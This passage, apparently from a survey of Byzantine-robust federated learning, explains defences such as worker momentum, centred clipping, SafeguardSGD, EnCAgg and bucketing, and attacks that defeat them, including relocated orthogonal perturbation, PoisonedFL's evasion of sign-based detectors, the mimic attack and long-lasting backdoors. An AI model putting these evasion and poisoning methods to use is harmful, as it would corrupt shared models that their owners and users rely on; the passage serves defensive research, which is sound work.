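Karimireddy and colleagues respond with worker momentum. Instead of its latest update $u_{i,t}$, each honest client sends a running average of its updates,

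$$m_{i,t} = (1-\beta)\,u_{i,t} + \beta\,m_{i,t-1} ,$$

where a larger $\beta$ gives earlier rounds more weight. Averaging reduces the honest clients' noise because it is independent from round to round. A constant bias stays the same size.

Suppose honest noise has a standard deviation of 1 in some parameter, there is no client drift, and a colluder adds a bias of 0.5. If every client sent a simple average over several rounds, the colluder would stand out more as the average became longer:

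| Rounds averaged | Honest noise | Colluder's bias | Bias in honest deviations | Honest values at least as far out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 62% |
| 25 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.2% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 | 1 in 1.7 million |

The running average gives older rounds less weight. With $\beta=0.9$, it reduces noise as much as a simple average over 19 rounds, and with $\beta=0.99$, as much as a simple average over 199 rounds.

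The honest clients do this averaging themselves, so the server needs no record of individual updates. Colluders can ignore the instruction, but averaging brings the honest values they hide among closer together. To stay at 0.5 standard deviations when the honest clients average over 100 rounds, a colluder has to cut its bias from 0.5 to 0.05. The excess loss is proportional to the square of the bias, so it falls by a factor of 100.

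This also explains why the averaging has to happen at the clients. Özfatura and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which momentum at the clients protected training better than momentum at the server. By the time a server averages its combined updates, it has already mixed the colluders' contributions with everyone else's, and averaging cannot separate them.

Long averages have a cost, because old updates belong to old versions of the model. The proof therefore ties the averaging to the learning rate: the longer the average, the smaller the steps. Under these conditions, the average squared length of the true gradient after $T$ rounds is at most of order

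$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{T}\left(\frac{1}{n}+\delta\right)} ,$$

which shrinks towards zero as training continues. With 100 clients and no colluders, the bracket is 0.01. With ten colluders it is 0.11, so training needs about eleven times as many rounds for the same guarantee. The full theorem also multiplies $\delta$ by the rule's constant $c$, which is 4,000 in the proof for centred clipping, so the formula says little about the number of rounds in practice.

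### Clipping around the previous round

Any robust aggregator in Karimireddy and colleagues' sense can follow the averaging. They recommend their own, centred clipping. The server starts from a reference point $v$, by default the previous round's combined update, and limits how far each client can pull it away:

$$g = v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (m_i - v)\,\min\!\left(1,\ \frac{\tau}{\|m_i-v\|}\right) .$$

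In the first section's example, six honest clients send 5, 9, 10, 11, 12 and 13, and an attacker sends −200. If the previous result was 8 and $\tau$ is 5, the honest numbers differ from the previous result by −3, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Clipping reduces the attacker's difference from −208 to −5. The seven differences then average 1, so the new result is 9, close to the honest mean of 10. Ordinary clipping around zero with a limit of 15 gave 6.4.

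The rule works best when the reference is already close to the honest updates. Worker momentum also helps keep it close, because running averages change little from one round to the next.

In 2021 Karimireddy and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients whose data came from one distribution. Five clients were malicious in most experiments. Without momentum, every rule they tried, including centred clipping, lost a lot of accuracy to the attack by Baruch and colleagues. Momentum generally improved all the rules, and centred clipping with momentum came very close to the accuracy of training without attackers. The same was true under inner-product manipulation, in which colluders send a scaled-down negative of the honest average. Karimireddy's team made that attack stronger by increasing the number of malicious clients to 11.

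Özfatura and colleagues later used a similar set-up and reported these accuracies under the attack by Baruch and colleagues, with five of 25 clients malicious:

| Rule | No momentum | β = 0.9 | β = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centred clipping, τ = 1 | 36.9% | 80.1% | 84.6% |
| Trimmed mean | 49.6% | 71.8% | 82.9% |
| Geometric median | 31.9% | 32.3% | 72.3% |

For comparison, colluders who only mislabelled their data left centred clipping at 85 to 87 per cent. Without momentum, centred clipping did worse than the trimmed mean, even though it uses the previous round. This is consistent with the theorem, because centred clipping on its own doesn't track clients either. With strong momentum, the two rules performed about the same.

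The two groups disagree about whether a large clipping radius $\tau$ harms training. Karimireddy and colleagues found similar accuracy for values from 0.1 to 1,000, whereas Özfatura and colleagues found that training was more likely to diverge at 10 or above.

### Why identities have to stay fixed

Averaging over time works only if the same clients are malicious throughout. If an attacker could take over a different fifth of the clients in every round, each client's long-run average would contain about a fifth of the bias, and no client would stand out. Karimireddy and colleagues note that the lower bound then applies to all rules, with or without memory.

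An attacker who can't take over new clients may be able to make the ones it already controls leave and return under new identities, with no history. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering all participants in advance, perhaps with some form of identification. This is easier for a group of hospitals than for the users of a phone keyboard.

Phones also take part too rarely to build up a long record. If a server picks 1,000 devices per round from a million, each device takes part about ten times in 10,000 rounds. Its ten updates were computed on ten very different versions of the model, so their average gives little information about the current one.

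### Removing clients whose totals wander off

A server can also keep the records itself and exclude suspicious clients. Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues (2020) proposed SafeguardSGD in *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent*, building on what they call concentration filtering. Concentration means that sums of independent errors stay within a predictable range. If an honest client's errors have a typical size of $\sigma$ per round, they add up to roughly $\sigma\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds, while a colluder's constant bias of $b$ per round adds up to $bT$.

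Suppose a server removes clients whose total deviates by more than $4\sigma\sqrt{T}$. A colluder with a bias of $0.5\sigma$ reaches that threshold after 64 rounds. To avoid removal for 10,000 rounds, it would have to keep its bias down to $0.04\sigma$. The server still lets some bias through, but the total bias grows only like $\sqrt{T}$.

Allen-Zhu and colleagues described SafeguardSGD as the first method to withstand two recent attacks and proved that it finds approximate local minima. Momentum with a robust rule has a weaker guarantee, since training might stop at a saddle point, where the loss is flat but not at a minimum.

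Karimireddy and colleagues object that the proof assumes honest noise never exceeds a fixed limit, which rules out even noise that follows a bell curve. They also object to how the method treats suspects. If the server removes them permanently, an honest client that crosses the threshold by chance never returns. If the server clears the list of suspects at regular intervals, the outcome depends heavily on the length of the interval, and colluders get a fresh start each time.

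### Turning the reference point against the server

Centred clipping limits how far each client's update can be from last round's combined update. Earlier attacks placed their updates near the average of the current round's honest updates. Özfatura and colleagues argue that this mismatch explains much of centred clipping's success.

For example, suppose the honest average is 3 units from the reference point, and a colluder adds to that average a harmful shift of length 1 at right angles to the line between them. The colluder's update is then 3.16 units from the reference point. With $\tau=1$, the server shrinks the whole difference to length 1, which leaves only 0.32 units of harmful shift. The other component, 0.95 units long, points towards the honest average and helps training. If the colluder instead adds the same shift to the reference point, the server doesn't clip the update, and the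 harmful shift keeps its full length of 1.

The reference point is hard to keep secret because the server sends out a new model every round. Anyone who knows the learning rate can work out the combined update from the change between one model and the next.

Centred clipping also does not restrict direction, so a colluder within the radius can push in any direction. Özfatura and colleagues' attack, relocated orthogonal perturbation, pushes at right angles to a direction close to the previous combined update. Momentum keeps that direction nearly constant, so the harmful shifts also stay aligned from round to round. The poisoned combined update then becomes the next reference point.

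With five of 25 clients malicious and $\beta=0.99$, the new attack reduced the accuracy of centred clipping on CIFAR-10 to 48.9 per cent, compared with 84.6 per cent under the attack by Baruch and colleagues. It also reduced the trimmed mean to 65.9 per cent and the geometric median to 52.6 per cent, although neither uses a reference point. Momentum still limited a lone attacker. One malicious client in 25 reduced centred clipping to 60.4 per cent without momentum, but only to 85.4 per cent with $\beta=0.9$.

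Checking the direction of updates would not have exposed these colluders. In one setting with $\beta=0.9$, the malicious updates had an average cosine similarity of 0.77 to the reference from the previous round, while the honest average had a similarity of only 0.2, so the honest clients looked like the outliers. The attackers in these experiments could see everything, but a version of the attack that used only the previous combined update was also quite effective.

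Özfatura and colleagues' own remedy makes the reference point harder to predict. Their sequential centred clipping sorts the clients by their similarity to the reference and then draws small mixed groups at random. It averages the updates in each group, clips that average around the current reference, and uses the result as the reference for the next group. With $\beta=0.9$, accuracy was nearly as high as without an attack.

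This protection has gaps. The first group is still measured against the old, public reference, and each later reference is at most $\tau$ from the one before. Colluders who imitate the current honest average may also end up in the same group, where they can reinforce each other. None of the tested attacks was designed to account for the random grouping.

The weakness is older than federated learning. *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) studied detectors that learn what normal network traffic looks like and flag departures from it. If an operator regularly retrains such a detector on recent traffic, an attacker can use "boiling frog" poisoning, adding a little more false traffic each time. The detector learns to treat the current level as normal, so the next increase again looks small. *The Frog-Boiling Attack* (Chan-Tin, Feldman and colleagues, 2012) applied the same idea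 to network coordinate systems, which estimate the delays between computers. In centred clipping, the reference point corresponds to the retrained detector.

### One direction for the whole of training

In *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) examined whether earlier attacks accumulate over rounds. Using MNIST and the trimmed mean, they measured what share of the parameters in the malicious updates changed sign from one round to the next. Under MPAF, the attack with fake clients, more than 35 per cent changed sign in every round. Under the attack by Fang and colleagues, about 10 per cent changed sign per round for nearly the first 1,000 rounds, and the model's error was high. The share then rose above 40 per cent, and the model recovered.

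By a rough calculation, such flips greatly reduce the attack's cumulative effect. A push of size 1 that always points the same way adds up to 1,000 over 1,000 rounds. If it reverses at random in 10 per cent of rounds, the typical total is about 95, and at 35 per cent it is about 43. Fang and colleagues' attack pushes against the honest updates, whose own signs probably become erratic once the model has nearly converged.

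Xie, Fang and Gong conclude that existing attacks cancel themselves out from round to round. The two attacks they measured support this, but they also apply the criticism to the attack by Baruch and colleagues, where a similarity of 0.94 between successive shifts suggests that the shifts do not cancel. That attack did little damage in their experiments, possibly because its shifts were too small. With about 24 fake clients and 120 honest ones in a round, its corrected formula gives a shift of only 0.23 standard deviations.

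In PoisonedFL, the colluders choose a random sign for each parameter at the start and keep it throughout training. These signs set the direction of the attack without using any data. Moving a model far enough in almost any direction ruins it, so the colluders don't need to know what honest clients are learning. Only the sizes of the changes vary. The colluders use the last change in the global model to estimate how large each parameter's honest changes tend to be, and imitate that pattern. They also check whether the model has recently moved in the chosen direction more than chance would explain. If it hasn't, the server is probably discarding their updates, so they make the updates smaller.

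The experiments had 1,200 honest clients and 240 fake ones, and the server picked a tenth of them each round. The fake clients did not know the defence or any honest client's data or updates. Most of the seven earlier attacks in the comparison received all the honest updates. The table shows the percentage of test images that the final model got wrong; random guessing would get 90 per cent wrong.

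| Defence | MNIST, no attack | MNIST, worst earlier attack | MNIST, PoisonedFL | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, worst earlier attack | CIFAR-10, PoisonedFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 2.1 | 6.8 | 75.3 | 34.8 | 45.0 | 90.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 2.1 | 11.3 | 88.7 | 34.7 | 67.7 | 90.0 |
| Norm clipping | 2.3 | 31.0 | 90.3 | 35.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| FLTrust | 3.4 | 12.6 | 88.7 | 34.8 | 46.5 | 88.8 |
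| FLAME | 2.9 | 4.3 | 88.6 | 37.5 | 43.3 | 80.1 |
| FLDetector | 4.7 | 99.7 | 90.0 | 34.5 | 90.0 | 90.0 |

FLTrust compares each update with one that the server computes from a small clean data set of its own. FLAME combines clustering with clipping.

Across five data sets and nine aggregation methods, PoisonedFL brought the model to nearly random guessing or worse in 29 of 45 cases. It was weakest on a data set of shopping records, where the model's error under FLAME rose only from 12.3 to 28.1 per cent. With only 5 fake clients for every 100 honest ones, the attack still broke every defence on CIFAR-10 except Multi-Krum and FLAME.

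Norm clipping limits how far the colluders can push the model in any one round, but the limited pushes still add up over many rounds. Xie, Fang and Gong also tried scaling down the model's total movement at the end of training. The error fell but stayed high, because the model had still moved in the wrong direction.

They did not test worker momentum or centred clipping as defences. In the arithmetic above, long averages expose a colluder that always pushes the same way. But each client in these experiments took part in only about one round in ten, which makes long averages harder to use.

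### Looking for clients that are too steady

FLDetector, one of the defences in the table, does track individual clients across rounds. According to Xie, Fang and Gong, it relies on an honest client's updates being consistent over time because they are all computed from the same local data, whereas invented updates should not be. PoisonedFL gets past this test by making its updates consistent too. Two earlier attacks, Min-Max and Min-Sum, also got past FLDetector on MNIST, leaving the model with errors of 95 and 99.7 per cent, although both had access to the honest updates.

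*Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) also reports that FLDetector often failed to identify malicious clients during training, and attributes this to differences between honest clients' data. It proposes FLForensics, which instead looks for the malicious clients after the attack, and which identified them with an accuracy of 1 or nearly 1 in all experiments. This is too late to protect the first model, but the server could then retrain without those clients.

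Xie, Fang and Gong reversed FLDetector's test by looking for clients that were too consistent. For each client, the server counted how many parameters changed sign between successive updates and averaged the count over recent rounds. It then divided the clients into two groups and flagged the group with fewer changes, unless the groups overlapped too much. This test caught PoisonedFL's fake clients because the signs in their updates never change.

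The attackers responded by reversing a small random share of the signs each round and making the corresponding changes tiny. Once the share exceeded about 8 per cent, the server no longer detected any fake clients on CIFAR-10, and the attack still ruined the model. At 8 per cent, roughly 15 per cent of signs differ from one round to the next, so the honest clients' counts of changed signs must have been either fairly low or widely scattered.

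This adaptation exploits the fact that counting signs gives a negligible change the same weight as a large one. The tiny entries would barely affect cosine similarity. If the other changes keep their relative sizes, two successive updates from an adapted fake client still have a similarity of about 0.92. Whether that looks suspicious depends on how similar an honest client's successive updates are, and these are also more similar when the client's local data differ from everyone else's.

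### Attacks that pause

Colluders don't have to attack in every round. In *EnCAgg*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) consider malicious clients that decide separately in each round whether to send a poisoned update or an honest one. Some rounds then contain no attack, while in others all the malicious clients may attack together. Sending honest updates can also raise a client's trust score, which it can exploit later.

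Pausing offers no advantage against a plain long-run average. A colluder that adds a bias of 0.5 in one round out of five has an average bias of 0.1, the same as one that adds 0.1 every round. Over 100 rounds, that is one honest standard deviation in the earlier example, and both colluders push the model equally far in total. Pausing helps against servers that quickly discount old rounds, reset their records or reward good behaviour.

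Pausing also weakens a backdoor, because honest training continues in the meantime. In the quadratic example, honest clients undo 1 per cent of the remaining shift per round, so half of it is gone after 69 rounds. An attacker who poisons every round can build up a shift 100 times as large as a single poisoned round produces. Poisoning every tenth round builds up only about 10.5 times the single-round shift, and poisoning every hundredth round builds up 1.6 times, which fades to 0.6 before the next attempt.

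Real backdoors can last longer than this. Honest clients rarely have examples with the trigger, so nothing in their data directly trains the model to ignore it. The backdoor fades because honest training adjusts some parameters that both the backdoor and ordinary inputs use. If the backdoor depends mainly on parameters that honest training hardly changes, the curvature of the honest clients' loss along those parameters is close to zero, and honest training does little to remove the backdoor. This may be one reason why the distributed backdoor, whose parts arrived two rounds apart, still worked 89 per cent of the time fifty rounds later.

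EnCAgg is a defence against malicious clients that come and go. It doesn't assume a fixed number of attackers, but the server has to know at least two honest clients. In each round, the server projects all the updates onto the two directions in which they vary most and groups those that lie close together. The distance between two known honest updates determines what counts as close. The server keeps the group that contains these two updates, or the nearest group if no other updates are grouped with them.

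The group might leave out honest clients with unusual data. A small neural network therefore generates artificial points around the group's edge, and the server repeats the grouping with these points included so that they can connect such clients to the group. The server then averages only the real updates in the final group. A limit on the distance from known honest clients stops colluders from forming a chain that gradually leads away from the honest updates. Zhang and colleagues report that this method outperformed the others they tested on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and MIND, a news recommendation data set, with both few and many malicious clients.

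EnCAgg judges clients by what they send in the current round, so past good behaviour does not help a colluder. This also makes it less suited to defending against slow attacks. The convergence analysis treats weak poisoning as a separate case, in which some malicious updates stay in the honest group, and it only limits their distance from the honest ones. A colluder within that limit can push in the same direction every round.

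## What benign client drift changes

Some honest clients, like colluders, push the model the same way in every round. A phone whose owner writes about tax law pulls a word predictor towards legal vocabulary for as long as the phone takes part. The earlier calculations for momentum and long averages left out this drift because they assumed that honest clients differ only through sampling noise.

### How local training pulls clients apart

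In federated averaging, a client takes many training steps on its own data before it sends its result to the server. Each step moves the client's model toward the one that best fits its own data, which is rarely the one that best fits all clients' data. *SCAFFOLD* (Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues, 2020) calls this movement client drift and proposes a correction for it.

Two clients and a single parameter $x$ are enough to show client drift. Client A's loss is $x^2/2$, which is lowest at 0. Client B's is $(x-10)^2/20$, which is lowest at 10. The average of the two losses is lowest at 0.91, where the clients' gradients are equal and opposite. If each client takes one step from there with a learning rate of 0.1, A moves down by 0.09 and B moves up by 0.09, so their average doesn't change. If each takes ten steps, A moves down by 0.59 and B moves up by 0.87, because A slows down as it nears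 its own optimum and B hardly does. Their average then moves up by 0.14, away from the best value. Training with ten local steps per round settles at 1.28. If the clients train all the way to their own optima, it settles at 5.

There is no sampling noise in this example. Noise comes from the batch a client happens to draw, so it changes from round to round and fades in an average. The gap between the two gradients at 0.91 is not yet drift in the strict sense either, because it exists before any client has taken a step. Most theorems bound only this gap. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, assume that

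$$\frac{1}{h}\sum_{j=1}^{h}\|\nabla f_j(x)-\nabla f(x)\|^2\le\zeta^2 ,$$

where $f_j$ is the loss of honest client $j$ and $f$ is the average loss of all $h$ honest clients. Local steps then magnify the gap. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, prove an error bound whose terms for unlike data grow with the number of local steps, and they suggest shrinking the learning rate in proportion. Outside the theorems, $\zeta$ here stands for the whole lasting difference, including what the local steps add.

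Client drift is different from a change in the client's data over time. If a user changes jobs, the phone's updates will differ from its earlier ones because its data have changed. A client can drift in every round even if its data never change.

*From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how data affect training, groups the features of data sets by the kind of variation they increase. A large number of classes and high-dimensional inputs mostly add noise within each client, while skewed labels, very small local data sets and differences between users mostly increase variation between clients.

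### More room for colluders

Suppose that in some parameter the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the clients' lasting differences have standard deviation $\zeta$. The honest updates then have standard deviation $\sqrt{\sigma^2+\zeta^2}$, which is 1.41 if both are 1. If 20 of 100 clients collude and stay within 1.5 honest standard deviations, they can deviate by 2.1 and shift the average by 0.42. Without the lasting differences, they could deviate by only 1.5 and shift it by 0.3.

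Larger batches don't help much when benign clients drift. Making batches sixteen times as large cuts the honest spread to a quarter without drift, but only from 1.41 to 1.03 with $\zeta=1$.

Experiments support this. Karimireddy and colleagues found that inner-product manipulation and the attack by Baruch and colleagues were much stronger when clients held different data, and that momentum alone did not stop them. Allouah and colleagues varied how unevenly they distributed CIFAR-10 images among 17 clients, two of them malicious. Under the attack by Baruch and colleagues, their defence reached clearly higher accuracy when the clients' data were more alike.

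Scattered honest updates also cancel each other out, so they offer less opposition to the colluders' common push. In *A Client-Level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning* (2025), Lai, Liu and colleagues present CollaPois, a backdoor attack that relies on this cancellation. The attacker trains one backdoored model in advance and gives it to all the colluders, whose updates then pull the shared model towards it. Lai and colleagues report that the attack needs few compromised clients and gets stronger as honest clients' data diverge.

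Client drift can increase colluders' relative influence because honest updates partly cancel when they point in different directions. Suppose 95 honest clients and five colluders each send an update of length 1, and the colluders' updates all point the same way, for a combined length of 5. The honest updates add up to a length of 95 if they also share one direction, but only about 9.7 if their directions are unrelated. Real training lies between these extremes and gets closer to the second as the model converges.

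### Honest clients who look like outliers

Robust aggregation rules can fail without any attacker when clients hold different data. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a digit recogniser on MNIST with 20 honest clients, and made the data imbalanced by giving each digit only a fraction as many examples as the one before. The table shows the test accuracy when all clients drew from the same distribution and when they held different data.

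| Rule | Same distribution | Different data |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.79% | 98.75% |
| Centred clipping | 98.78% | 98.78% |
| Krum | 97.95% | 89.90% |
| Geometric median | 98.62% | 82.60% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 97.72% | 80.36% |

According to Karimireddy and colleagues, an accuracy of 80 or 90 per cent here means that the rules produced a model that had learned only the two or three most common digits. The test images must therefore have been as imbalanced as the training data, since such a model would score only 20 or 30 per cent on a balanced test set. If each digit had 45 per cent as many examples as the one before, for instance, the two most common would make up 80 per cent of the images and the three most common 91 per cent.

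The cause is the assumption that some update near the middle can represent all clients. When each client holds different digits, no single client's update can represent the rest. Larger batches would help if the clients differed only through noise, but they can't add other digits to the data of a client that holds only sevens.

Discarding an honest update does more harm when the same client is discarded every round. In the first section's example with seven clients, the trimmed mean discarded an honest 13 together with the attacker's −200. If the 13 came from noise, the rule would probably discard a different honest client in the next round, and over many rounds it would use all the honest clients about equally often. If the 13 came from the client's data, the rule would discard that client every time. Karimireddy and colleagues conclude that a rule has to pick all the honest clients about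 equally often, not just avoid picking attackers.

The benchmark somewhat exaggerates the problem. Nguyen and colleagues warn that researchers often test on MNIST with extreme splits, such as two digits per client, which few real deployments would resemble. In most organisations' data, common classes would appear at every client.

### Why longer averages stop helping

Averaging a client's updates over $k$ rounds divides the variance of the noise by $k$ and leaves the drift alone. If a colluder adds a constant bias $b$, the number of honest standard deviations by which it stands out is

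$$\frac{b}{\sqrt{\zeta^2+\sigma^2/k}} .$$

The example in the previous section had $\sigma=1$, $b=0.5$ and no drift. Adding drift with $\zeta=0.5$ changes the outcome completely:

| Rounds averaged | Deviations without drift | Deviations with drift | Honest values at least as far out, with drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 65% |
| 25 | 2.5 | 0.93 | 35% |
| 100 | 5 | 0.98 | 33% |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 1 | 32% |

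The last column assumes that drift is normally distributed across clients. The score never exceeds $b/\zeta$, so when the colluder's bias $b$ equals the size of the drift $\zeta$, about a third of the honest clients look at least as suspicious as the colluder, however long the server waits. An attacker can therefore keep its bias at that size throughout training.

Rules that exclude clients by their running totals have the same problem. In the earlier SafeguardSGD example, the server took 64 rounds to remove a colluder with a bias of $0.5\sigma$. It would remove an honest client just as quickly if that client's data shifted its updates $0.5\sigma$ from the average.

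A bound from September 2026 has the same two parts. Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning*, consider honest clients who send running averages with momentum $\beta$. Let $D$ be the average squared distance of these running averages from their mean over $T$ rounds. With probability at least $1-p$,

$$D\le 2C\,\frac{1-\beta}{1+\beta}\Big(1+\frac{1}{h}\Big)\log\!\Big(\frac{T}{p}\Big)\,\sigma^2+2\,\bar G ,$$

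where $C$ is a constant and $\bar G$ is the average squared gap between the honest clients' gradients and their mean. The fraction in the noise term is 1/19 for $\beta=0.9$ and 1/199 for $\beta=0.99$, so stronger momentum makes that term about ten times smaller. The term for unlike data contains no $\beta$ at all.

The bound limits how far honest clients scatter. Multiplying it by $\kappa$, the worst-case ratio between a rule's squared error and the honest spread, bounds the squared error of the combined update. For momentum with a robust rule, Allouah and colleagues prove a bound on the squared length of the final gradient that contains $36\,\kappa\zeta^2$, plus terms that shrink to zero as training continues. The noise falls like $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds, while the $\zeta^2$ term stays constant.

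Comparing each client with its own past would avoid the problem, because the client's drift affects both periods and cancels out. Suppose a colluder behaves honestly for 100 rounds and then adds a bias of 0.5 for 100 more. Its two averages differ by 0.5, which is 3.5 times the standard deviation of 0.14, whatever its drift. But this test would miss a colluder who attacks from the first round, and it could flag an honest user who changes jobs. It also assumes that a client's drift stays constant while the model changes, which is at best roughly true.

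### Twins and copies

Drift helps the server when it looks for copies. Suppose every honest update consists of a common vector of length 1, a lasting part of length 2 that comes from the client's data, and noise of length 0.5. If the clients' data are unrelated, two honest updates have a cosine similarity of

$$\frac{1}{1+4+0.25}=0.19 .$$

Identical updates from colluders have a similarity of 1 and stand out. Without the lasting part of client drift, honest updates would have a similarity of 0.8, and a threshold at that level would reject about half of all honest pairs.

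Two honest clients with the same kind of data, as two hospitals serving the same city might have, share the lasting part as well as the common one. Their similarity is $5/5.25=0.95$, so a server with a threshold of 0.8 would reject both. Averaging their updates over 25 rounds raises their similarity to 0.998, while that of unrelated clients stays at about 0.2. FoolsGold compares sums of past updates, so it would give these two hospitals almost no weight.

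The server may lose a lot of useful information if it discards updates for being similar. If only two clients hold examples of a rare disease, their updates resemble each other for that reason, and the model needs both.

### Colluders who copy an honest client

In the mimic attack, which Karimireddy and colleagues designed for settings where clients' data differ, the colluders pick one honest client and all send exact copies of its update in every round. The copies contain nothing false and deviate no more than the original.

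The attack works by giving one client too many votes. With 20 honest clients and five colluders, the copied client has 24 per cent of the weight instead of 5. If $\bar u$ is the honest average and $u_*$ the copied update, plain averaging gives

$$\frac{20\,\bar u+5\,u_*}{25}=\bar u+0.2\,(u_*-\bar u) .$$

The shift is a fifth of the copied client's own deviation. It is small if all clients hold similar data, but otherwise it points in the same direction every round.

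Krum reacts far more strongly, because the copies are each other's nearest neighbours. With 25 clients, five of them malicious, five of the 18 distances in the copied update's score are zero. If honest updates are all about equally far apart, the copied update scores 28 per cent lower than any other, so Krum selects it every time and the server trains on a single client's data.

The results fit this explanation. On MNIST with a fifth of the clients malicious, Krum reached 90.36 per cent accuracy when all clients drew from one distribution, since one client's data then represent everyone's. When each client had different data, Krum fell to 37.33 per cent, the coordinate-wise median to 64.27 and the geometric median to 78.93. Plain averaging still reached 92.73 per cent in that setting, more than any of the robust rules, including centred clipping at 91.53.

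Karimireddy and colleagues argue that a server cannot filter out colluders who copy a real client's update, because nothing distinguishes them from that client. This is true if the server only tests how far each update deviates from the rest. But exact copies are easy to find, and FedCut removes them along with the client they copied. If each colluder added a little noise to its copy, the colluders would look like clients with similar data.

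An attacker could probably carry out this attack without access to an honest client's updates, by having one of its own clients train honestly on unusual data and the others copy it. Copying an honest client can skew the model towards that client's data or ruin its accuracy on other data, but it can't plant a backdoor of the attacker's choice.

The attack's damage depends on the set-up. Allouah and colleagues ran it on MNIST with four malicious clients out of 17 and very uneven data, and Krum still reached 86.78 per cent accuracy. They gave each client a random, uneven mix of digits, whereas Karimireddy and colleagues describe sorting the images by digit before dividing them, which leaves each client with fewer different digits. Allouah and colleagues also reported the highest accuracy reached at any point in training. In their experiments, the attack by Baruch and colleagues did far more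 harm, reducing Krum's accuracy to 10.19 per cent.

### An error that more rounds cannot remove

The previous section's lower bound applied to rules that ignore who sent what. Karimireddy and colleagues prove one for unlike data that applies to every algorithm, with or without memory. For any method, some training problem exists on which the expected excess loss is at least of order

$$\frac{\delta\zeta^2}{\mu} ,$$

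where $\delta$ is the malicious fraction and $\mu$ the curvature of the loss. It is the earlier bound with drift in place of noise.

Keeping a record of each client no longer helps the server when honest clients have consistently different data. In the earlier example, ten of 100 clients sent 3.16 and the rest sent 0. The record exposed the colluders only because random noise would not make the same ten honest clients send 3.16 every round. But ten honest clients with unusual data would do so. The server would then receive the same numbers from the same clients whether the ten were honest or colluding, so its estimate would be off by at least 0.16 in one of the two cases, regardless of the number of rounds.

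No cleverer rule can escape this, but the assumptions can fail in the server's favour. The bound vanishes if a single model fits every honest client's data perfectly. All honest gradients are then zero at the optimum, so honest clients agree more and more as training goes on, and colluders have less and less to hide behind. Karimireddy and colleagues express this by replacing the constant $\zeta^2$ with a limit that shrinks along with the gradient:

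$$\frac{1}{h}\sum_{j=1}^{h}\|\nabla f_j(x)-\nabla f(x)\|^2\le B^2\,\|\nabla f(x)\|^2 .$$

Their proof requires $B^2<1/(60c\delta)$, where $c$ is the constant in the rule's error bound. If $c=1$ and a tenth of the clients are malicious ($\delta=0.1$), honest gradients can typically differ from their average by at most 41 per cent of the average's length. With $c=4{,}000$, the value *Learning from History* proved for centred clipping, the limit would be 0.6 per cent.

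Karimireddy and colleagues consider it typical for a large shared model to fit every client's data perfectly. This is plausible for digit recognition, where people agree on the labels, but less so for a phone keyboard. If one person always continues "see you at the" with "match" and another with "office", no shared model can predict both with certainty unless its input identifies the user.

Letting each client keep part of the model private deals with that case. Toso and colleagues train a shared network that turns inputs into features, and give each client an output layer that it never sends to the server. These private layers absorb the differences between clients. Under the paper's assumptions, the gap $\bar G$ for the shared part then shrinks with more rounds and more data per client, so no permanent error remains. The assumptions include that one set of features suits every client, that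 training starts close to it, and that the malicious fraction is small enough.

They tested this with 50 honest and five malicious clients per round. Both versions used Allouah and colleagues' nearest-neighbour mixing, which averages each update with its nearest neighbours, followed by Krum. Under the mimic attack, the private layers raised accuracy from 46.4 to 88.5 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 70.3 to 92.4 per cent on FEMNIST, a set of handwriting samples divided by writer.

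The CIFAR-10 figures are weak evidence about resistance to attack, because each client held images from only two classes and Toso and colleagues measured accuracy on each client's own kind of data. A client with a private output layer therefore only had to tell two classes apart, where guessing is right half the time, while the shared model had to choose among ten. On FEMNIST, which provides better evidence, accuracy with private layers stayed near 90 per cent even with only ten honest clients against five malicious ones, while the fully shared model fell well below its accuracy without an attack.

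### Mixing updates before comparing them

Karimireddy and colleagues also propose a fix for the robust rules, called bucketing. The server shuffles the updates, averages them in small groups of $s$ and applies its robust rule to the averages. The expected squared distance between the averages of two honest groups is $s$ times smaller than between two honest updates. Because the server reshuffles in every round, a client with unusual data is grouped with different clients each time, and the rule no longer leaves out the same clients in every round.

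A single colluder contaminates its whole group, so the malicious share can rise by a factor of $s$. Five colluders among 25 clients can spoil five of 13 pairs, or 38 per cent. In groups of three they can spoil five of nine, which is a majority. The proof for Krum allows at most a quarter of the groups to be malicious, so with a fifth of the clients malicious it permits no grouping at all. The experiments used pairs anyway, on the same data as before:

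| Rule | No attack, alone | No attack, pairs | Mimic, alone | Mimic, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 89.9% | 93.3% | 37.3% | 53.2% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.4% | 95.6% | 64.3% | 78.6% |
| Geometric median | 82.6% | 97.3% | 78.9% | 91.2% |
| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% | 91.5% | 92.6% |

Centred clipping, which keeps part of every client's update instead of choosing among them, hardly needed this help. Karimireddy and colleagues recommend it for practical use, but they set a large clipping radius of $10/(1-\beta)$, which is 100 for $\beta=0.9$. If few updates were that far from the reference point, the rule was close to plain averaging, which did equally well in these two tests but has no protection against a large update. Özfatura and colleagues later broke centred clipping by attacking its reference point.

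Allouah and colleagues object that bucketing depends on luck, because an unlucky shuffle can put colluders in too many groups. Their nearest-neighbour mixing involves no chance. If a rule has a worst-case ratio of $\kappa$ by itself, mixing guarantees a ratio of at most

$$\frac{8f}{n-f}\,(\kappa+1) .$$

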